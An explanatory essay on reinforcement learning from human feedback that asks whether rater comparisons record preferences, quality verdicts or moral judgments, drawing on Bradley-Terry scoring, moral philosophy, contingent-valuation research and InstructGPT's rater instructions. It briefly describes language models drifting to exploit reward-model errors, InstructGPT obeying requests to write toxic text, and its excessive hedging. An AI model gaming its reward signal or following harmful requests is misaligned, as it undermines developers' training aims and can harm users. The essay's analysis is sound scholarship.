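# Do AI Raters Record Moral Judgments or Preferences?

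## How comparisons become training data, and what is disputed about them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pre-trained model writes fluently, but it also reproduces whatever the text contained, including things no developer would want in a product. Developers therefore show people two or more responses to the same prompt, ask which is better by some measure, and use the answers to make the model more likely to write the kind of response people chose. This report calls these people raters; researchers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. A comparison is a rater's choice between responses to one prompt.

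Researchers broadly agree on how the method works but disagree about what the comparisons record. Some think they record what raters like, and conclude that a system cannot learn from them what it ought to do. Others point out that developers usually ask raters for a judgment rather than for what they like. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, describes a common assumption in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. The assumption is that a machine matches people's values by matching their preferences. Li reports that philosophers increasingly see problems with it.

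### From two responses to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a pair of responses from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, as a running example. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

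Accuracy is the most obvious reason for the rater's choice, since Zuma left office in 2018, but the rater may have liked the caveat or the fuller sentence. The training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with no field for the reason. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues more generally that simply picking one response leaves out the rationale and, where two principles conflict, hides how the rater weighed them.

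Some developers collect more than a bare choice. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The scale had no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. The developers still reduced the eight points to two labels, chosen and rejected, before training. Lambert adds that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, so a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

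Developers next build a reward model, a second model used only to score responses. They commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on the collected comparisons until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) mentions that when several raters have judged the same responses, developers combine their answers before building the reward model, for instance by majority vote.

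Once the reward model is trained, developers no longer need a person to look at every response. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards the answers that score well. Because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for the raters, the language model can drift towards responses that exploit its errors. To limit this drift, developers maximize the average score minus a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved since this stage began. Newer methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Coyne holds that nearly all of his questions about what raters are doing also apply to these methods,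 since the human data are the same.

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and developers can use the result as the reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, says comparisons are for questions with no right answer to check against, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Even there, a language model may do the comparing in place of a person, which costs much less. In one variant, Constitutional AI, the model applies written principles that people have chosen. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) states that all the leading laboratories use RLHF, but the company statements it cites date from the time of Google's Bard and the first Claude models. Lambert more cautiously says that professional workforces produce the data for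 the most popular models, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI comparisons in the latest ones. Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring a response, though these too often depend on human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) likewise generates rubrics from labeled pairs and checks that each rubric supports the original choice. *JudgmentBench* (2026) gives some reason to keep using human comparisons. The researchers built a known order of quality into the outputs, and annotators recovered that order far better by comparing than by filling in rubrics (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15). A comparison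 also took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for a rubric. The advantage was smaller for individual pairs, where the better output won 67 percent of the time with comparisons and 54 percent with rubrics.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had a chatbot to train. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it says:

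P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees both responses to prompt x will choose A. On the right, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of responses A and B, shortened to r(A) and r(B) when the prompt is fixed. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number z into a number between 0 and 1, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88.

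Nobody observes the scores. Developers observe choices and work backwards, looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. Suppose that 100 raters see the same two responses and 70 choose A. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The best-fitting d is the one that maximizes

70 ln σ(d) + 30 ln(1 − σ(d)),

and the maximum falls where σ(d) equals the observed share, 0.7. Solving for d gives ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. (A real reward model fits a great many pairs at once with one set of parameters, so a single pair will seldom get exactly the gap that suits it best.)

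Only the difference between the two scores is meaningful, because scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the 70 choices exactly as well as scores of 10.85 and 10. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. No point on the scale therefore marks the line between an acceptable response and an unacceptable one, and a response can score well simply because the responses it was compared with were worse.

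Suppose those 100 raters were asked "Which response do you like more?" Another 100 see the same pair but are asked "Which response is less harmful?", and again 70 choose A. The fitted gap is 0.85 both times, because the formula has no term for the question and equal counts give equal scores. Wording can still affect the scores by changing how many people choose A, and Coyne cites a considerable literature on how much small changes in a question can alter the answers. But the scores alone don't show which question the raters were answering. To find out, one has to look at the instruction they read and how they interpreted it.

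The field's vocabulary does not help much either. Liu and colleagues describe r both as the quality of a response, which suggests a standard that the response meets or misses, and as a "latent utility", an economics term for the unobserved strength of a person's preference. The mathematics is the same under both names. The classical theorem that justifies talk of utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, does not settle the matter. It assumes preferences that are complete and consistent in certain ways, and Lambert argues that essentially none of its assumptions hold in RLHF. For example, people's preferences drift while they are labeling and change with the framing of the task.

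### Tastes, verdicts and moral judgments

"I don't like olives" reports the speaker's taste. It makes no claim about what others should choose, so a person who loves olives has no reason to disagree with it.

"This knife is blunt" is a verdict, a judgment that something meets or fails a standard, and it doesn't depend on what the speaker enjoys. He can give a reason for it (the knife won't cut a tomato), and he can be mistaken (he was using the back of the blade).

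A moral judgment is a verdict by a moral standard, such as "It was wrong of her to read his letters." Many other verdicts, including the one about the knife, don't use a moral standard.

A comparison could express a personal preference, a judgment of quality or a moral judgment, and raters record all three by clicking the same button. One rater picks the chattier answer because she enjoys chat, another picks the summary that leaves out nothing important, and a third rejects a joke because it degrades the people it is about.

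The objection to treating such clicks as moral guidance predates their use in chatbots. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) accuse many AI designers of the naturalistic fallacy, deriving what ought to be from what is. They give the example "Few people are honest; therefore, dishonesty is ethical." This argument is invalid because it draws an ethical conclusion from a premise that makes no ethical claim. One could fix the logic by adding a premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people display, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery.

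*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also argues that what people choose, and even what they already believe, cannot by itself settle what a system ought to do, because people could be mistaken. Preferences can also be malicious or harm the people who have them, and people who have lived with deprivation may want less than they deserve because they have learned to expect little.

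*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) applies the objection to rater comparisons. A person who ranks one output above another might be expressing a deep ethical commitment or a passing whim, conforming, misreading the options, or trying to steer the system's future behaviour. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri argues that we can't tell the cases apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

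This objection combines two complaints that need different answers. The first is that no collection of facts about people yields an "ought" without some further premise. The second is that a rater's choice doesn't reveal why she made it, but this complaint is weaker when the choice is considered together with the rater's instructions. A rater who is asked for the less harmful response and chooses on a whim has done the task badly. Her click may look like everyone else's, but the instruction gives some reason to expect that most of the other raters were trying to answer the question.

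The reply to the objection starts from that instruction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters in RLHF are typically judging whether an output meets criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, rather than reporting their own preferences as users. On this view, their choices derive from those criteria and are verdicts, in the sense above, on how good a response is as a response of a certain kind.

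If that is right, the thirty raters who chose B may differ from the other seventy in more than taste. When a question has a definite standard, one of the two groups is wrong, and it makes sense for a developer to check answers against agreed examples. Low agreement on a matter of taste is no sign of error. However, the reply does not show that the verdicts are moral ones. It also does not justify moving from "raters judged A better" to "A is better", because the 2020 argument holds that no "ought" follows from facts, including facts about what people believe.

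It also depends on what developers asked. Coyne observes that developers almost always name a value, such as harmfulness or helpfulness, but a task can also ask only which output the rater prefers. He argues that an answer to that question need not be evidence about anything. He suggests that a representative group of raters could give such answers with a kind of authority, much as legislators do when they vote, and their choices would then count because of who made them.

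## The argument that raters give verdicts, and the objections to it

The verdict reading is the claim that rater comparisons record verdicts and not reports of taste. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Developers ask raters a question that contains an evaluative word, such as "better", "helpful" or "harmful".
2. A rater who answers sincerely and competently applies the concept behind that word to the responses in front of her.
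3. To apply the concept is to judge how the responses measure up to a standard, which is different from reporting a liking.
4. Most raters answer sincerely and competently.

If all four are true, most comparisons record verdicts.

Anyone can check premise 1 by reading the instructions, and it is false for any project whose developers asked only which response the rater preferred. Premises 2 and 4 concern what people do with an instruction, so they need evidence about actual raters, who may interpret "helpful" in different ways or choose a response without having an opinion. Premise 3 is the only philosophical premise.

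None of the four premises mentions morality. The strong form of the verdict reading, on which comparisons record moral judgments, needs a fifth premise, that the standard is a moral one and raters apply it as a moral standard. Suppose a developer asks raters which of two summaries is better, and every rater answers carefully. Their answers are verdicts about the summaries, but they have little or no moral content.

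Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a weaker version of the verdict reading. They call the raters' verdicts goodness-of-a-kind judgments, such as how well a robot achieves its goal or how well a response follows the instructions. These judgments don't settle whether a response is good overall, or good for the user's life as a whole. Developers use them as data to teach a model an approximation of a standard such as harmlessness. On this account, people who describe RLHF as matching a model to human preferences mistake the data for the standard the model is meant to learn.

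Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think a reward model may be a reasonable guide in the context where raters made their judgments but probably won't generalize beyond it. For example, learning what makes a good answer to a coding question doesn't teach a model whether the person who asked should take a break.

If raters give verdicts, the majority can also be mistaken. When most raters fail to notice that an image is sexually demeaning, the data are wrong and the image is still just as harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might select the people whom a harm would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about its effects. This reason makes sense only if raters are judging something they can know more or less about, rather than reporting a taste, such as whether they like olives.

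### A test for words

Premise 3 gets some support from the fact that a person can say "B is more harmful, but I like it better" without contradicting herself, as she might after laughing at a cruel joke. If "more harmful" only reported how little she liked something, her sentence would mean "I like B less, but I like it better", which is nonsense. "More harmful" must therefore mean something else. "Better" passes the same test when the speaker names the kind of thing being judged, as in "This is the better translation, but I prefer the old one." Words that do report a liking fail the test, since "I find B more enjoyable, but I enjoy A more" makes no sense.

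A word can pass the test without expressing a verdict. "B is longer, but I like it better" also makes sense, and "longer" doesn't evaluate anything. The test also concerns what words mean, not how raters choose. A rater may read the word "harmful", feel a vague distaste for one of the responses and click on the other.

### Good answers and good deeds

Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot how to open a particular lock, and the chatbot gives two responses. The one that is accurate, complete and easy to follow is the better answer, but many people would also say the chatbot shouldn't have given it.

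Peter Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, explained how both judgments can be true. "This is a red book" splits into two claims, that the thing is red and that it is a book. "This is a big flea" doesn't split, because if it did, a big flea would also be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach calls "red" a predicative adjective and "big" an attributive one, and he argues that "good" works like "big". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, they can pool their information and conclude that it is a red car. They couldn't work out that it is a good car this way, because what makes a thing good depends on what sort of thing it is.

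Geach concludes that a good chess move need not be a good human act, even though a chess move is a human act. Similarly, a good answer to a burglar's question need not be a good thing to tell him. Raters who judge A the better response haven't thereby judged that giving A was morally better, so the strong form of the verdict reading doesn't follow from the weaker one.

A defender of the strong form can accept all this and reply that goodness of a kind is sometimes moral. Geach himself treated morality this way. He thought that a good human act is good as a human act, and that calling an act good could guide anyone's choices because everyone has to choose how to act. Calling a tennis stroke good doesn't guide everyone in this way. Whether a rater's verdict is moral then depends largely on the kind of thing she has in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers of general-purpose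 systems should aim at the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't presume to know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the values behind a request, and might refuse to harm other people. A rater who held responses to that ideal could mark down the lock-picking instructions by a standard that was partly moral.

Developers don't always name a kind of thing precise enough to settle the matter. Geach argued that words such as "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply any standard of goodness. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, and Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good event. "Response" is a little more specific than "event", but when a developer asks which response is better, one rater may compare the responses as answers to a question, another as pieces of prose, and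 a third as things for a company's product to say in public. Many philosophers reject Geach's larger claim that nothing can be just plain good, but the problem with "better response" doesn't depend on that claim.

### Helpful, harmful and thick concepts

A developer who asks about harmfulness or helpfulness leaves less room for such differences. But the two words aren't equally close to morality, and an idea from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) helps to explain why. Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage thick. The facts restrict where they apply. For example, a man can't be treacherous towards people who never trusted him. A person who applies one of these words also usually gives a reason for or against doing something. "Good", "right" and "ought" are thin, because they convey approval or a demand with very little description.

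"Harmful" has both features of a thick concept. A response is harmful only if it makes someone worse off or is likely to, and this is normally a reason against giving it. "Helpful" also mixes description with approval, but what counts as helpful depends on somebody's aim, good or bad. A guide to picking locks helps both a burglar and a tenant who has lost her keys, so someone can call it helpful without taking a position on burglary.

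Almost every moral code forbids some ways of injuring people, so a rater who marks one response as more harmful comes closer to a moral judgment than one who marks it as more helpful. But she may still not have made one, because something can be harmful without being morally wrong, as frost is to seedlings. Harm to people is also only one consideration among several. A doctor who gives a patient an accurate but terrible diagnosis may cause great distress and still be right to speak. A rater could, without contradiction, call the frank response more harmful and think it the one the patient deserved.

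Philosophers also disagree about whether the description in a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation. R. M. Hare thought it could, and held that a thick word combines a description with a separate act of commending or condemning. Williams replied that an outsider could not learn where to apply such a word without grasping, at least in imagination, the concern behind it, though the outsider need not share that concern. Paid raters may likewise apply a word competently without sharing the concern behind it. Geach imagined someone who had no interest in cricket but understood it perfectly and could explain what made a good batting wicket. A rater might identify harmful responses with the same detachment. She would be giving verdicts, and some of them could be mistaken, but a developer could not learn much from them about her own moral views.

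In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) use the word "thick" to criticize preference data, including RLHF data. Like Spizzirri, they object that a ranking doesn't record the reason for it. They imagine one group that defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another that wants limits because human dignity and safety come first. A system that receives only the two groups' rankings can't represent the argument between them, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

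This criticism is compatible with the 2024 paper, with which it shares authors, because a rater can give a verdict for good reasons and the developer can then discard those reasons. Edelman and colleagues also point out that researchers need some theory of value before they can decide what to ask. To learn whether someone values integrity, they might ask the person to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but they would know to ask this only if they already understood integrity. A developer who writes "harmful" into a question likewise supplies a concept that nobody could recover from the raters' clicks alone.

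### Preferences that already include moral reasons

An economist might object that reporting a preference is compatible with making a moral judgment. In ordinary speech a preference is often just a liking. But Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that economists should understand preferences as total comparative evaluations. These are rankings that take in everything the person considers relevant, including moral reasons. For example, a woman who loves foie gras might refuse it because of how farmers treat the geese. In Hausman's sense she prefers not to eat it, and her moral judgment is part of that preference. Evidence that raters make moral judgments would therefore not count against the view that they report preferences.

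The objection is correct, so the verdict reading needs to be stated more carefully. Verdicts contrast with reports of taste rather than with all preferences, because a ranking that takes into account everything a person cares about will usually reflect some verdicts too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish some of the things people call preferences. Welfare preferences concern only what is good for the person who holds them. All-things-considered preferences concern overall goodness, including social and moral considerations. Elicited preferences are whatever a given alignment method draws out of people, and they may be neither of these. In one example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting the answers is enough if the developers want to know what would please people in the short run, but it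 could mislead them if they want a judgment that accounts for law and morality. In that case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving copyright holders a veto.

In a variation on this case, a rater compares two stories. A is gripping but copies a living novelist, while B is original but rather dull. She says that she enjoys A more and that A is the better story. When the developer asks which story is less harmful, she chooses B because of the novelist, and she chooses B again when he asks which one the model should have produced, all things considered. Her answers are consistent, even though they favor A twice and B twice. If the developer had asked only which story was better and treated her answer as approval of copying, he would have concluded the opposite of what she thinks.

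In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished two kinds of preference. A person's subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, whether or not they are self-interested. Her ethical preferences are the ones she would have if she considered only impersonal social considerations. Harsanyi suggested that she could find them by imagining that she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. He used this device to argue for a form of utilitarianism, but one can accept the distinction without accepting that conclusion. An ethical preference is both a preference and a moral judgment. Rater data might contain some ethical preferences, but a developer would need a reason to think that the raters had taken the impersonal point of view, and asking raters which response they would like to receive gives them no reason to take it.

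### If moral judgments express attitudes

Expressivists think that a person who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, rather than describing it. Liking is an attitude too, so if expressivists are right, there may seem to be no difference between judging and liking.

Expressivism is compatible with premise 3, partly because expressing an attitude is different from reporting one. "I disapprove of lying" reports the speaker's attitude, and it is true if she disapproves. According to expressivists, "Lying is wrong" expresses disapproval without reporting it. They can therefore accept that a moral judgment isn't a report of taste, as premise 3 requires. They reject the view that the judgment describes a moral fact.

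Expressivists also have good reason to distinguish moral attitudes from mere likes and dislikes. Charles Stevenson, who developed an early form of the theory in the 1930s and 1940s, observed that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief, with each wanting to change the other's attitude. People who like olives seldom need everyone else to like them. Allan Gibbard later argued that to think an act wrong is, roughly, to accept norms under which guilt and anger about it make sense. A norm covers cases that the person hasn't met yet. If a rater condemns one response and accepts another just like it, a colleague can fairly ask her to explain the difference, and she may have to revise one of her answers. She doesn't have to explain why she laughed at one joke and not the next. An expressivist can therefore say that some comparisons express a norm the rater accepts and others express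 what she happens to like. A model could learn from the moral comparisons which norms people accept, but whether those norms are correct would remain a further question.

Many of the verdicts that developers want aren't moral, and Geach gave reasons to think that "good" is mainly descriptive in such cases. Some philosophers at Oxford held that to call something good is primarily to commend it. Geach replied that he could call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without intending to commend him. The Oxford philosophers argued that the traits that make a knife good are different from those that make a stomach good, so if "good" keeps a single meaning, the constant part must be the commendation. Geach answered that a word can keep a single descriptive meaning even when the traits vary, and he compared "good" with "the square of". No single number gives the square of every number when you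 multiply by it, but each number has a definite square. He also argued that once we know what a knife is, what counts as a good one doesn't depend on people's tastes. If he was right, a rater who calls one summary better than another is describing the summaries, even if expressivism is the correct theory of moral words.

Geach later made an argument that also applies to moral words. People can use these words in "if" clauses without condemning anything. A developer who writes "If a response is harmful, reject it" has not disapproved of any particular response. Yet "harmful" has to mean the same in the instruction as in the rater's answer, or the rater couldn't follow the instruction. Expressivists have offered many replies, and philosophers still dispute whether any of them works.

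### The same dispute over willingness to pay

Environmental economists had a very similar argument long before there were AI raters. Some things people value, such as clear air over a national park, have no market price. To estimate one, economists use contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state how much they would pay. The theory treats each answer as a hypothetical purchase, in which the stated amount is the most a person could give up and still prefer having the clean air.

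Mark Sagoff (1981), in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, objected to policies that depend on this measure of value. He argued that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to achieve what they think is right or best for the community. He used himself as an example. He had saved fifty dollars by fixing a couple of traffic tickets, then helped to vote the corrupt judge out of office. He loved his car and hated the bus, but he voted for candidates who promised to tax gasoline to pay for public transportation. He applauded the Endangered Species Act although he had no use for the Colorado squawfish.

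Sagoff thought we should examine the reasons behind a citizen's opinion. Cost-benefit analysts believe environmental policy should be efficient, and they don't ask one another how much they would pay for that belief. He saw no better reason to ask environmentalists to put a price on theirs. His later article, *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods* (1998), recommends a method closer to a jury, in which people discuss the public interest with good information and try to reach a consensus. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) endorses many of Sagoff's arguments but rejects his division between the roles of citizen and consumer. It argues that the conflict is between values a culture shares, some about protecting nature and some about consumption.

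If Sagoff was right, one person can rank the same options in two ways, and which ranking a researcher gets depends on the question. This helps the verdict reading, because developers can choose what they ask raters. But psychologists who studied these surveys found reason to doubt that people always answer the question they are asked.

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, proposed that people who offer money for a public good are buying moral satisfaction. They asked respondents how much personal satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes, and the causes rated highly tended to attract the largest offers. They had earlier found that people would pay almost as much to clean up the water in one region of Ontario as in all of it. This would be strange if people were buying clean water, but it is less strange if they were expressing support for it, since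 they may support it just as strongly in one region as in the whole province. Kahneman and Knetsch thus agreed with Sagoff that the sums weren't ordinary prices, but their explanation was less flattering to citizens.

In a larger study, *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) tested whether different questions produce different rankings. They gave 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum short headlines about public problems, such as a loss of fertility among reptiles on the Mexican coast. Some people stated how much they would contribute to a remedy. Others rated their support for government action, the satisfaction they would get from contributing, or the importance of the problem. The four questions produced very similar rankings of the problems by average answer. Kahneman and Ritov concluded that the averages measured the same public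 attitudes, meaning general tendencies to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, drew the same conclusion about jurors who set punitive damages in dollars.

These findings challenge premise 2 more than any of the philosophical objections do. Developers infer what raters judged from the word in the question. But the museum visitors may have relied on much the same feeling to answer four different questions. A rater asked "Which response is less harmful?" might likewise choose the response she feels better about.

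The museum study is only indirect evidence about raters. Similar group averages can conceal individuals who answered differently. The researchers also asked the people who rated importance to give their first reaction as quickly as possible, and told them there were no right or wrong answers. An employer would be unlikely to give those instructions to someone who had to apply a set of guidelines. An attitude may also be moral. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann (2001), in *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation*, attribute some of the odd results in these surveys to people whose offers rest at least partly on ethical beliefs.

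The Ontario result suggests a check that developers could make. They could give separate groups of raters two versions of a dangerous response, identical except that one endangers ten people and the other a thousand. Raters who are judging how much harm a response would do should normally score the second version as worse. If both groups gave the same marks, they might be expressing an attitude to the topic. Each group should see only one version, because the difference is hard to miss when both are on the screen. Kahneman and Ritov point out that a person may offer more money for A than for B when she considers each alone, and still choose B when she has to pick one. Likewise, raters who compare responses side by side could rank them in the opposite order to the one their separate scores would have given.

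## InstructGPT: raters applying their employer's standard

When a company publishes its instructions to raters, readers can easily check whether it asks them an evaluative question. OpenAI published some of its instructions for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons. The model is long obsolete, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the raters' work closely in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. For each of roughly 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, a rater ranked between four and nine responses, which could supply between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

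### What OpenAI asked for

The paper's appendix prints an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations, in which raters judged the outputs of the trained models. OpenAI told them to check that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each word. A helpful response follows the user's intention and answers the question they meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. It is also clear, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful response is accurate and doesn't mislead, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should correct the premise. A harmless response causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and doesn't harm equipment, property, the environment, or institutions that human wellbeing depends on.

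These definitions don't mention what the rater enjoys. Helpfulness depends on what the user wanted, which the rater had to infer from the prompt and could get wrong.

Much of the standard isn't moral either. For example, misunderstanding what a user means by "football" doesn't wrong them. Contractors marked only 1.1 percent of the reward model's training prompts as requesting a moral judgment, and 6.9 percent as containing sensitive content. The first figure probably understates how often morality mattered, because a prompt can raise a moral problem without requesting a moral judgment. Still, nearly half the prompts were requests for text such as stories and advertisements, and many of the rest were for facts, ideas or summaries.

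OpenAI gave raters rules for when the three criteria conflicted. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. A rater could still favor the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications or medical advice. If two responses were about equally helpful but had different faults, the rater had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user. If she couldn't tell which one was more likely to do so, she marked a tie.

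While raters were producing the training data, however, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training a model to refuse harmful requests involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The reward model was therefore trained on rankings that followed priorities its designers didn't hold. InstructGPT usually did what users told it to, even when this could cause harm. When researchers instructed it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

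The change of rule supports the verdict reading. A rater who worked on both stages could rank the same pair one way for training and the opposite way for evaluation without any change in her tastes or moral views. OpenAI doesn't report giving raters the same pairs under both rules, so nobody knows how completely they switched, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how instructions affect the data. Some indirect evidence suggests that raters paid attention to their instructions. OpenAI had told them to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and the trained model's answers hedged too much. When the model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that their instruction was partly responsible.

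Early in the project, OpenAI also asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful". It dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the response. Toxic text could do harm in a chatbot, for example, but help someone train a filter that detects it. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a response denigrated a protected class. If the researchers had only wanted to know whether raters disliked a response, raters wouldn't have needed to know how people would use it.

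The instructions for borderline cases fit the verdict reading less well. OpenAI told raters to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. That is a question about preference, although it limits the preference to a particular role. OpenAI also told raters to use their best judgment when the trade-offs were difficult. The hardest comparisons may therefore reflect the raters' own tastes more than the easy ones do.

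### Choosing raters who agreed with the researchers

OpenAI screened candidate raters. The researchers first labeled a set of prompts and responses for sensitive content, meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also measured agreement on rankings of overall quality. They then scored the responses candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on both the labels and the rankings, and six out of seven for the written responses, but they describe the final choice as subjective.

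Once the raters had started work, the researchers who wrote their instructions answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

Raters on the trained team agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also recruited a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and used none of its work for training. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

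Two people who pick between two responses at random will agree half the time. Suppose instead that every pair has one correct answer under the instructions, that there are no ties, and that each rater finds the correct answer with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726,

which gives a p of about 0.84 if raters do better than chance. On these assumptions, each rater misapplied the standard about one time in six.

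However, people with similar tastes could produce the same agreement rate without applying any standard. Some pairs also probably had no correct answer. If researchers disagree with each other about a quarter of the time, as they did over summaries, "the employer's standard" may not determine which response is better in many of the pairs that raters disagree about. Most of these disagreements don't appear in the training data, because OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor label most comparisons.

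Ouyang and colleagues wrote the raters' instructions and settled the edge cases, so they say that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They also mention the preferences of the raters and of the customers whose prompts they used, and they don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of the model's standard.

Coyne likewise treats InstructGPT as a case in which raters extend their designers' judgments to new examples. But he argues that a rater told to check whether responses are helpful, truthful and harmless could be unsure whether to follow company policy, her own understanding of the words, or her community's. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is weak evidence against his argument, since fewer than half of the contractors replied,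 and a rater who noticed only one interpretation would also have found the instructions clear.

### Stating what a standard requires

A lawyer may tell a client that he ought to pay £80 in income tax without thinking that the tax is fair or that people have a duty to obey the law. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such statements detached. In a committed statement, by contrast, the speaker accepts the standard she applies. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses two more of Raz's examples. In one, an Orthodox Jew asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in Jewish law what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that the friend isn't giving his own view of what the man ought to do. In the other, a man who eats meat warns a vegetarian at a dinner party, "You should not eat this dish." Another vegetarian could say the same sentence as a committed statement.

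The Catholic's answer is a verdict because he is applying a standard, can cite the rule he relied on, and can get Rabbinical law wrong. But his answer is not evidence that he accepts that law, just as Geach's expert could identify a good batting wicket without caring about cricket. A rater may similarly apply OpenAI's instructions without accepting them, or she may agree with them completely, and her label will be the same either way.

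Suppose a user asks for a short advertisement for payday loans. Response A is accurate and catchy. Response B is duller and opens by advising readers to try a credit union first, which the user didn't request. A rater believes that payday lenders exploit the poor, and she thinks it would be morally better for the model to write B. But she is producing training data, and OpenAI has told her to put helpfulness to the user first, so she ranks A above B. A colleague who has no objection to payday loans does the same. If either had chosen B, the researchers could have told her that she had made a mistake, whatever she thought of the lenders.

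Both raters later see the same pair in the final evaluation. Harmlessness now comes before helpfulness, and both treat lending as a high-stakes domain, so they can't choose A just because it is much more helpful. Both rank B first. Neither rater has changed their mind about payday lending, though someone who took the labels for moral opinions would conclude that both had. The first rater's label matches her own view only this second time.

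Actual raters may not fully separate the two. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that some labeling involved value judgments, which a contractor's beliefs and background could affect. For example, a rater has to decide whether a response is only "slightly" less harmless than another, and someone who despises payday lenders may see more harm in A than her colleague does. Her labels could then contain some information about her moral views. To separate that information from the effect of the instructions, a developer would need to ask her another question, such as which advertisement she would have chosen if the decision had been hers.

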